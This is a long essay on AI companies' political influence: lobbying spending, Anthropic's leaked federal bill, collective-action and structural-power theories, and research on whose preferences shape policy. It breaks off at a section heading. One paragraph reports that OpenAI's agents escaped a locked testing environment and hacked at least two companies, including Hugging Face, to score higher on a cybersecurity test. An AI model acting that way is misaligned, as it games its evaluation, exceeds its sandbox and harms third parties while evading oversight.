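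According to the Washington Post, quoted in FlowingData (2025), many of the richest people in technology resented the Biden administration's criticism and policing of their industry, while Trump's party embraced cryptocurrency and promised to limit AI regulation. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, partly agreed. He told a podcast that Democrats "really did alienate a section of Silicon Valley" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *One of Silicon Valley’s most prominent Democrats*). The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* quotes Andreessen as saying that he and his companions walked out of a White House meeting, stood in the West Wing parking lot and decided they were for Trump.

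Taxes mattered too. The Foundation for American Innovation says Horowitz was shocked by a Democratic proposal to tax unrealised capital gains, meaning increases in the value of assets the owner hasn't sold. The founder of a private company might owe cash on shares that are hard to sell. This is a reason for caution about the survey, because a founder may support higher taxes on the rich in general and still oppose the tax that would affect founders most.

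Many of those who switched parties may therefore have kept the same policy views. Founders already disagreed with Democrats about regulation in 2017, and the disagreement became more important once a Democratic administration regulated their industry. But they also disagreed with Trump about trade and immigration, so those who switched to supporting him must have cared more about regulation and taxes, or expected to gain from being close to power.

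The alliance is also unstable. Kotkin writes that in 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, condemned "the horror we are seeing in Minnesota", while OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff that the immigration enforcement agency ICE was "going too far". Kotkin concludes that technology's oligarchs change their politics as conditions change.

### An industry that needs the government

AI companies also depend on government decisions far more than the typical company in the 2017 survey did. In April 2025 the Trump administration exempted computers and many chips from its new tariffs, sparing data centres a large cost. That July the president ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres and the power lines that serve them. The Defense Department is an important customer that can also punish its suppliers. It designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company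 refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take over the work.

Export rules had an even stronger effect. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

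A libertarian could welcome tariff exemptions and quicker permits, since both mean less government. But a company that needs an exemption has a reason to please whoever grants it, and libertarians warn about that kind of relationship. Many in the industry also want federal law to override state AI rules. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026) reports that the technology industry and venture capitalists praised the White House's March 2026 call for such a law. There are practical arguments for a single national rule, but using central power to stop states from governing themselves is an odd cause for a libertarian. "Libertarian" still describes what many founders think about regulating products, but it is a poor description of an industry that seeks so much from government.

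### Where AI firms disagree

By 2026 the industry had divided over regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and other investors want light rules and back a super PAC, Leading the Future. Anthropic has funded a rival group. It has also disagreed with other large developers over particular laws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports one such disagreement, over a proposal to make developers hire independent evaluators to assess their models for catastrophic risks every four months.

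An accident then brought some of the rivals closer together. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman, long a leading supporter of fast AI development, said afterwards on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

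A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The list of signatories copied that day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. By early August there were 1,324 signatories, according to Willison (2026). Nolan names senior signatories including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI also supported the idea as a company, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

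The signatories asked for less than the publicity suggested. They wrote that the world lacks the tools to slow frontier AI deliberately, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause later, rather than a pause now. In September Amodei called for an actual slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call.

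These companies turned to the government, although each could have slowed down without permission, because they face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that two labs both believe racing is dangerous, and each would rather that both slowed down than that both raced. Each lab can gain by overtaking the other if the other slows, and if the other races, slowing down would lose it customers and make the world only a little safer. So each lab races whatever the other does, although both would prefer a rule that bound them equally.

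A firm can therefore sincerely ask for a rule even if it is unwilling to follow that rule alone. But a firm with no intention of slowing down risks little by making the same request when no such rule is likely to be adopted soon. Support for a general principle is thus weak evidence of a firm's motives, and weaker than support for a particular law that would impose specific burdens.

### Why would a company ask to be regulated?

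The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's leaders are worried. If so, they should support some rules that would lose them money or allies, and their record on this is reasonable. In December 2026 Amodei published a long account of his work on AI laws, beginning with SB 1047, a 2024 California safety bill. According to 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, Amodei thought the bill would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and all of them hated it. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill and called the governor, who vetoed it anyway. After California passed a milder law, SB 53, Anthropic pushed for stronger ones in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts.

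This is Amodei's own account, and there is room to doubt how much he helped. At Anthropic's suggestion, legislators changed the bill so that California's attorney general could not sue a developer for careless practices before a catastrophe had happened. This made the bill easier to pass but weakened it where prevention matters most. The quarrel with the Defense Department is better evidence that Anthropic will lose money for a principle, although that principle concerned how the government may use AI rather than how it may regulate AI companies.

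A more suspicious explanation is that large firms want rules because small rivals can't afford to follow them. The economist Bruce Yandle named the general theory "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for the day. Politicians could then serve the bootleggers' interests while citing the Baptists' moral reasons. In AI, researchers who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists and established developers the bootleggers. A company can be both, since its leaders may sincerely believe their warnings and also see that regulation would benefit the company.

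How well the theory fits depends on which companies a rule covers. The House draft by Obernolte and Trahan places its binding duties on developers that have trained the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. Small start-ups would be exempt, so the draft would do little to help large firms compete against them. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, has warned that safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). His warning is stronger for laws whose threshold is based on how much computing power a model needs, because a small company can rent a lot of computing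 power before it has much revenue.

The suspicion is also stronger when rules would affect competitors that give their models away. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that it instead published its own statement, denying that it had ever advocated a ban on such models but calling for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, so a crackdown would directly protect Anthropic's business. It might also slow the spread of dangerous abilities, as Anthropic argues, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason influenced its position.

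Finally, a firm may support a mild law to avoid a harsh one. If so, its support should arrive when harsher rules become likely, and the law should include clauses that stop anyone from adding to it later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the strictest had made little progress, while more modest ones that mirrored what the industry already did had become law. But this explanation fits Anthropic's campaign in the states badly, because a company that wanted only to avoid strict laws would be unlikely to promote stricter ones in five states.

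### The leaked Anthropic bill

A better test came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to members of Congress. The draft would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies for catastrophic risk. But Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the evaluators would need no licence and would certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

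The draft also made it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The department could win only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). The judge would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not also require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model alone.

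The draft would override the main safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and it would stop states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, so any stronger rule would need a new act of Congress. Hashim considers the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of an earlier House draft by Obernolte and Trahan, although he thinks the newer draft has better provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Supporters of regulation also had doubts about the earlier House draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its override of state laws.

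Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in legal language, and that the draft didn't contain everything Anthropic wants in law. He compared blocking a model to the urgent orders that courts can issue against dangerous workplaces. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue in court later. Mowshowitz has the better argument on this point, because a court can compensate a company for a week of lost sales more easily than it can recall a model that has already escaped.

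In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for the episode. He said his team had gone beyond its task and worded the override of state laws too broadly, and that he had not read the text because it was never a serious attempt to pass a bill. This may well be true, but it only partly excuses him, since members of Congress could have used the draft as a starting point whether or not he had read it.

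The draft fits the theory of avoiding tougher rules quite well. Hashim points out that stronger state laws were imminent when Anthropic circulated it, and that the draft would have removed them without letting any federal agency replace them. It fits the bootleggers theory badly, because the weak evaluators and the high bar for blocking would have helped every frontier developer, including Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic also had a motive that none of the three explanations covers, since the government had already forced it to suspend two models and branded it a supply chain risk. Mowshowitz, quoted by Hashim, thought the company feared enforcement against itself more than it feared a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone. A company in that position has an honest reason to want judges involved, but the draft goes much further than it needs to protect Anthropic, because the judge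 must defer to nobody and weigh the harm on only one side.

Sacks used the phrase "regulatory capture" for a different proposal, Amodei's November plan, under which the government could block risky training. A company's support for a rule isn't enough to prove capture. If industry approval were enough, the White House's plan to override state laws, which investors praised, would count as capture too. It would also be odd for Anthropic to seek, for its own advantage, a government power to halt its own training. The charge would fit the leaked draft much better, but because the draft regulated frontier developers too lightly, which is the opposite of Sacks's worry.

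So the firm that has campaigned most openly for regulation drafted a bill that would have made its own models hard to stop. This supports the weaker form of the second premise, that firms resist the rules that would constrain them most. Anthropic responded to criticism within three days of the leak, when Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. But critics could object only because somebody had given the draft to a newspaper, and the drafts that companies give legislators usually stay private.

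## How do AI firms influence government?

Anthropic could give Congress a draft bill because it employs people to write them. Most of the people the bill would have affected had never heard of it. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why this is normal. Small groups organise easily when each member has a lot at stake. Large groups usually fail to organise when each member has little at stake, even if their combined stake is bigger.

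### Five firms against 100 million people

Suppose a rule would give five AI firms $2 billion each and cost 100 million people $200 each. The firms would gain $10 billion and the public would lose $20 billion. Suppose also that a $100 million lobbying campaign would raise the rule's chance of passing by ten percentage points. That increase is worth $200 million to each firm (10% of $2 billion), so a single firm would pay for the whole campaign even if the other four contributed nothing.

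The public could pay for an equally large campaign if everyone gave $1. If that campaign cut the rule's chance of passing by ten points, each person would save $20 on average. But anyone can keep the dollar and still save the $20 if everybody else pays, and if nobody else pays, one dollar achieves nothing. Even an evening spent reading about the rule is worth more to a person than the money their own effort is likely to save them. So the public loses $20 billion without opposing the rule, even though no individual has made a mistake.

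Olson thought large groups could overcome this problem by compelling people to pay, as some trade unions do, or by offering members a benefit that outsiders can't get, such as cheap insurance. His theory doesn't explain as well why people join causes out of conviction. A rich donor can also pay on everyone's behalf, as Anthropic did with its $20 million gift to Public First Action, but then the donor chooses which of the public's interests to defend.

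The economist George Stigler applied similar reasoning to regulatory capture. In the summary of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, he argued that small organised groups win favourable rules by lobbying the legislators whose committees oversee their industry.

AI firms also have organised opponents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central AI regulator, lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among the interests that AI threatens and that might try to sway such a regulator. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counted more than 3,500 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2025. Software and services companies accounted for only 30% of them.

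Media companies that fight AI firms over copyright have a lot at stake, so they organise, as Olson would expect. But they have little reason to spend money on dangers that fall on everyone, such as a catastrophic accident, so advocacy groups are left to lobby on those. Truthout reports that groups concerned with AI risk and civil rights do hire lobbyists on military AI, but that the large defence firms far outspend them.

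### Direct lobbying

Companies report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The figures below are in millions of dollars. Amazon's second-quarter figure comes from Stan (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*. The other figures come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

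| Company | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 7.1 | 5.99 |
| Amazon | 4.4 | 4.36 |
| Google | 2.9 | 3.57 |
| Anthropic | 1.6 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | 1.0 | 1.2 |

In the second quarter, Microsoft spent $2.69 million on lobbying, Oracle $2 million and Nvidia $1.25 million. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, again the most of any large technology firm (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). That was barely more than the $5.8 million it had spent a year earlier (Axios, 2025, *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up*). The growth in lobbying has come from the AI developers. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later.

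*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (October 2026), from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on lobbying in the third quarter, 23% more than in the second and 61% more than a year before. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the figures above for that quarter add up to only $4.4 million. POGO may have counted the fees of outside lobbying firms twice, since a company's own total should already include them. The growth rates are therefore safer to use than the $7.5 million.

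Published totals for Google's lobbying spending also differ. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts spending by its parent company, Alphabet, at $5.3 million for the second quarter, perhaps because it counts more subsidiaries. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, also counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, or about three for every five members of Congress.

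Some of this lobbying is defensive. While Anthropic was fighting the Defense Department over military use of its models, its filings listed military procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" among its lobbying subjects. Between April and June, its lobbyists met officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, and members of both chambers of Congress. One of their main subjects was export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed on the company in June. Other lobbying is more aggressive. According to Issue One, Meta tried to add a clause to a Senate bill on children's online safety that would have given the industry immunity from child safety and privacy claims, ending thousands of lawsuits.

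The most valuable access may not appear in lobbying filings. Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and Marc Andreessen sit on a White House advisory council on AI. Members of such a council advise the president at his invitation, while lobbyists have to ask for a meeting.

The firms don't all use this access for the same purpose. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight and that Anthropic has paid to promote it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

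### Is that a lot of money?

Meta spent $26.29 million on lobbying in 2025, more than any other company, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. But the technology industry's spending is not exceptional. Issue One counted $41.8 million for 11 technology companies and their trade associations in the first half of 2026, while drug and health-product companies together have spent more than $300 million a year since 2020. LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data* puts all federal lobbying in 2025 at $5.33 billion, so Meta accounted for about 0.5 per cent of the total.

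The sums look even smaller next to the firms' revenues. Even Meta's 2025 lobbying bill came to only about 16 cents per $1,000 of its 2024 revenue, which was more than $160 billion. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts the American AI market's 2025 revenue at about $41 billion. Lobbyists therefore earned roughly $3 per $1,000 of AI revenue, though some of the $130 million came from clients outside the AI industry.

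Gordon Tullock, a founder of public choice theory, asked why companies spend so little on politics when policies can be worth billions to them. Olson's theory suggests that a firm needn't spend much if hardly anyone is spending money against it. Some influence also costs firms nothing, and federal lobbying is only part of what they do spend. They also spend money on state lobbying, advertising, research grants and elections. AI companies, executives and investors had spent over $180 million on elections by September 2026, according to the Campaign Legal Center.

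### What experts saw in early 2024

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues looked for channels of influence that don't appear in spending reports. In January and February 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts for 40 to 60 minutes each: two current or former congressional staffers, five researchers, six people from American civil society, three from the European Union and one from Britain. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

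| Channel | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Influence on academics | 10 |
| Information management: choosing what to disclose or withhold | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to admired executives and engineers | 7 |
| Influence on the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
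| Deliberate delay of official procedures | 1 |
| Flooding officials with information | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |

Hiring between government and industry, shared group identity, personal networks, influence over auditors and standards bodies, and public relations each came up in three to six interviews.

The sample was small and not random, and the counts show which channels experts had noticed, not how much each one changed policy. Only four interviews treated donations as important, but the industry's large election spending came after those interviews, so a similar study today would probably rank donations higher.

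Wei and colleagues use "regulatory capture" to cover both rules that are too weak and rules that keep out competitors, if industry influence produced them and they harm the public. Most of their interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They worried mainly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three discussed firms using rules to hold back competitors, which is what Sacks and many other opponents of regulation fear. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is hostile to central regulation but also plays down this fear, saying technology companies have been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats against competition".

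### Hiring between government and industry

Two of the experts independently cited Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. He later helped found the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted Mistral from some requirements. Another expert recalled that the top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI, though Wei and colleagues don't show that this was because of the aide.

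People who move between government and AI companies bring contacts and knowledge of how officials think. Officials who hope to work for an AI company may also be reluctant to offend it. But the same hope could lead them to write complicated rules, because companies pay more for people who understand those rules.

Two of the experts said this was not yet a major issue, while others expected more of it once governments had AI rules to enforce. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, wants the next Democratic administration to keep senior people from AI companies out of its top posts, especially in AI policy and procurement. That would reduce conflicts of interest but also exclude many of the people who know most about the technology.

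### Money for research and advocacy

Universities can rarely afford the computing power that large models need, so many academics depend on companies for it. One expert told Wei and colleagues that this dependence favours research useful to the company that owns the computers. Another recalled asking a group of people who were very critical of corporate influence, at a conference on fairness in AI, how many had ever been affiliated with Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and said that a large share had.

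A company can benefit from such funding without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer pointed out that it can find people who already agree with it and pay for them to be heard. Even if every researcher is honest and independent, officials will still hear some opinions far more often than others.

Funding can also make an institution cautious. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, began as a team at the think tank New America, which had received millions of dollars from Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt. In 2017, New America parted with the team about two months after the team's leader praised a European fine against Google. New America denied that Google influenced the decision. The dispute was about monopoly rather than AI, but AI policy groups that depend on a few large donors, including groups that want stricter rules, have the same reason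 to be cautious.

Trade associations do much of the industry's advocacy. One, TechNet, spent $25 million on an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI. An association can also make its largest members' view look like an industry consensus, and one expert considered the appearance of consensus "by far the biggest channel of influence".

### Supplying the expertise that officials lack

Officials often consult AI companies because they have nobody else to ask. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, warns that regulators struggle to hire specialists because private companies pay more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how, as a result, policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to dominant companies, which have interests of their own.

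Industry's help is often useful, which makes its bias hard to remove. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing where former senior officials, then working for a cryptocurrency exchange, mixed useful information about cybercrime with points that suited their employer. Legislators who need such witnesses probably can't reliably separate the two.

The clearest AI case is Anthropic's draft bill, which the company says a few congressional offices wanted to see. An office without its own AI lawyers saves weeks of work by starting from such a draft, but it also starts from the company's choices about who may block a model and what a judge must consider. Its staff can dispute the clauses in the draft but may not notice what it leaves out.

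Companies sometimes pay for expertise inside government too. Wei and colleagues cite a 2023 Politico report that Google and Microsoft helped fund congressional staff working on AI. The former staffer thought that more technical knowledge sometimes made an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. The staff may have absorbed the industry's outlook, or they may have been able to recognise unworkable rules.

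### Framing the debate

Framing affects which questions officials ask. Safety tests look like delays to officials asking how the United States can win an AI race with China, but like basic precautions to those asking how to prevent an AI disaster. Wei and colleagues heard that companies regularly use the race framing with policymakers. One expert also thought that the heavy focus on AI-generated text and images had drawn attention away from AI in policing, surveillance and war.

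Companies can also shape the debate by acting before legislators do. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on how it would manage the risks of stronger models, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One expert said such announcements "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. CSIS found that modest state bills that mirrored existing industry practice fared best, which is consistent with this. But legislators might copy a company's practice because it works, or because they know that companies can meet it.

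More recent research also finds that framing is common. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, examined 100 news articles about four events between 2023 and 2025: the final EU negotiations over the AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fitted patterns of corporate capture. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and the evasion or disputed interpretation of laws such as those on copyright and privacy.

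The two studies used different methods and both put framing at or near the top, so it is probably common. But journalists can report a public speech more easily than a private meeting, so a count of news stories will favour framing over quieter channels. Birhane and colleagues also treat "regulation stifles innovation" as a sign of capture, although the claim is sometimes true. Thierer argues for it at length and in good faith, and officials who find it convincing are not captured merely because companies like it too.

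Oxford Political Review's *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* (2025) criticizes governments for treating large technology companies as impartial experts. Officials are less likely to discount an AI company's account of AI than a tobacco company's view of lung cancer, partly because few other people know as much about AI.

### Structural power

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business would be powerful even if it never lobbied. In a market economy, governments leave most decisions about jobs and investment to companies. An official can forbid a company to do something but can't usually order it to build a factory, so governments have to attract investment with policies that companies like. Because voters tend to blame the government for unemployment, whoever caused it, politicians consider what business wants even when no one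 lobbies them.

Lindblom later compared the market to a prison. If a reform worries investors, they invest less and people lose their jobs, so the reform is punished without any conspiracy. This power is hard to detect, since the best evidence for it would be a bill that nobody dared to introduce. A government's dependence on an industry is easier to measure.

#### Growth and the stock market

One measure is how much AI investment adds to economic growth. Building a data centre adds less to US GDP than it costs, because chips and other equipment made abroad do not count towards American output.

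If AI investment had raised GDP by 0.6% and the whole gain disappeared in one year, the country would lose about a quarter of a normal year's growth. An incumbent facing an election would dread that, but the country could bear it in exchange for a rule that prevented a disaster. Most proposed rules would reduce GDP by far less, because they would slow some projects rather than end AI investment.

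The stock market may be a stronger source of influence for the firms. In late 2025 seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Much of that value comes from advertising, phones and online shopping, so their AI business accounts for less than a third of the index. Even so, a law that seemed to threaten AI profits could visibly reduce the retirement savings of millions of people on the day it was announced, while the disasters it prevented would go unseen.

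Lindblom's argument is strongest where a company can invest elsewhere. A firm choosing a site for a data centre can make states compete for it, but it can't move the building afterwards. A frontier developer would also find it hard to leave the United States, because it would risk losing staff, customers and access to chips. States are therefore easier to pressure than the federal government, and the pressure works best before construction begins.

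#### Military and government customers

The government also depends on AI firms as suppliers. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* reports that the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The following month, the company offered two of its products to all three branches of government for $1. Such a low price can create dependence, because switching is expensive once an agency has trained its staff and built its procedures around a product.

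Yet the agreement did not protect Anthropic when it refused two military uses of its models, because the Defense Department could turn to OpenAI and Google. A government with several suppliers can punish one of them. It would have much less choice if all of them refused the same request, or if one firm's models became far better than the rest. So the firms' structural power over the military depends mostly on their acting together, and competition between them has kept that power weak so far.

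#### Information about the models

Governments depend on AI firms most heavily for information. Only the developer knows everything its own tests found, whereas investment figures are public and a ministry can compare suppliers' prices. Experts told Wei and colleagues that companies often withhold important facts about their models and how they made them. One example was GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI disclosed less about it than about earlier models, and less than was then normal in the industry. Another expert feared that companies might answer official inquiries slowly or incompletely.

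Companies have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing the details of a model helps competitors, and publishing its weaknesses may help criminals. But these reasons are weaker for a confidential report to a regulator, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding a trade secret or an embarrassing test result.

This dependence also affects the debate about whether to regulate at all. A legislator who wants to know how dangerous a new model is, or how much a safety rule would cost, has to rely largely on the company that the rule would bind. A law could require companies to disclose more with little loss of growth or investment, but until it passes, those companies are also the main source of evidence on whether it is needed.

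## When does business influence decide policy, and when does it fail?

Comparing what a company asked for with what governments did is a better measure of its power than its spending or access, because a company can lobby hard and still lose. Political scientists have made this comparison for thousands of American policies, and since 2024 there have been enough fights over AI laws to attempt it for AI.

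### Do governments follow the rich?

The best-known attempt to measure who influences American policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each question, Gilens estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He also recorded the positions of 43 major interest groups and checked whether the change happened within four years. When Gilens and Page looked at middle-income opinion by itself, changes with more middle-income support were more likely to happen. When they added the opinions of the affluent and of interest groups to the statistical model, the effect of middle-income opinion almost disappeared, while the other two effects stayed large. They concluded that average citizens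 have "little or no independent influence".

But the affluent and the middle class usually want the same things. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien used the same data and found that majorities of both groups agreed on 1,594 of the policies, or 89.6%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 98 times and the middle class 87 times, a gap that chance could easily explain. When the rich favoured a change and the middle class opposed it, the change happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% when the positions were reversed. Some of the changes the rich won were liberal, such as wider access to the abortion pill RU-486.

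Gilens had tried to get round the overlap by studying only policies on which two income groups' support differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this step created the appearance that the government ignores most people. Four invented policies show how this can happen:

| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
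|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| B | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| C | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| D | 60% | 40% | 30% |

The average chance that a policy is adopted is 30% whether 20%, 40% or 60% of the poor support it, but rises from 20% to 40% as support among the rich grows. The government may follow only the rich. The same numbers would also appear if it gave both groups equal weight, and if policies that the rich like more than the poor do had a ten-point higher chance of adoption for some other reason, such as support from business. From A to B, and again from C to D, both groups' support rises by 20 points and the chance of adoption rises by ten. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each set of cases disappears or reverses in the combined data.

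Enns argues that opinions in Gilens's data are too similar across income groups to show whether the government treats everyone equally. When he treated the public as a single group, public opinion and the positions of business groups both predicted whether a policy was adopted, with effects of roughly similar size.

None of this work measures the influence of billionaires. Gilens's "affluent" person had a family income of about $155,000 in 2022 dollars, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, could earn between them. In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires …”?* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman therefore asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much. Enns replied that it had, because people who believe that politicians ignore them have no reason to take part in politics. Gilens, Page and Enns all find, however, that organised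 business has some influence of its own.

The data also cover only questions that pollsters thought worth asking. Companies lobby on many questions that pollsters don't ask, such as whether an AI auditor should need a licence.

### The advantage of the status quo

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues wanted to find out what lobbyists work on. Between 1999 and 2002 they picked organisations at random, giving more weight to those that lobbied most, and asked a lobbyist at each one about the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from famous ones such as trade with China to obscure ones such as payments to clinical social workers in nursing facilities. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials and followed each issue for about four years.

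After four years, policy had not changed on six out of ten issues. When it did change, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Baumgartner and colleagues also combined each side's lobbying spending, campaign donations, staff, members and other resources into one index, and found only a weak link with success that could have been due to chance. Defending the existing policy predicted success much better than resources did.

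Part of the reason is that rich groups often oppose each other. Banks have tried for decades to stop credit unions, which are non-profit lenders owned by their members, from expanding. According to *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), the banks often lose because credit unions have a friendly regulator and a small-town image. Even an unopposed campaign can fail. Nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% telephone tax that dated from the Spanish-American War, and only two members of the House voted against abolishing it. The Senate never got to the bill, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for it was gone.

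Lobbying money may still matter despite these results. If each side spends more whenever its opponent does, their spending may cancel out, but a side that stopped might still lose. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) reconciles Baumgartner with Gilens in a similar way, arguing that total spending cancels out while the positions of a few entrenched groups still matter. The sample also undercounts disputes inside regulatory agencies and courts, where companies may do better. And an old policy may itself result from an earlier business victory.

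The status quo in AI policy has favored different sides at different times. In 2023 the United States had almost no law on frontier models, so companies that wanted none only had to block new bills. Once states began to pass laws, companies that wanted to remove them needed Congress to act.

### What does a donation buy?

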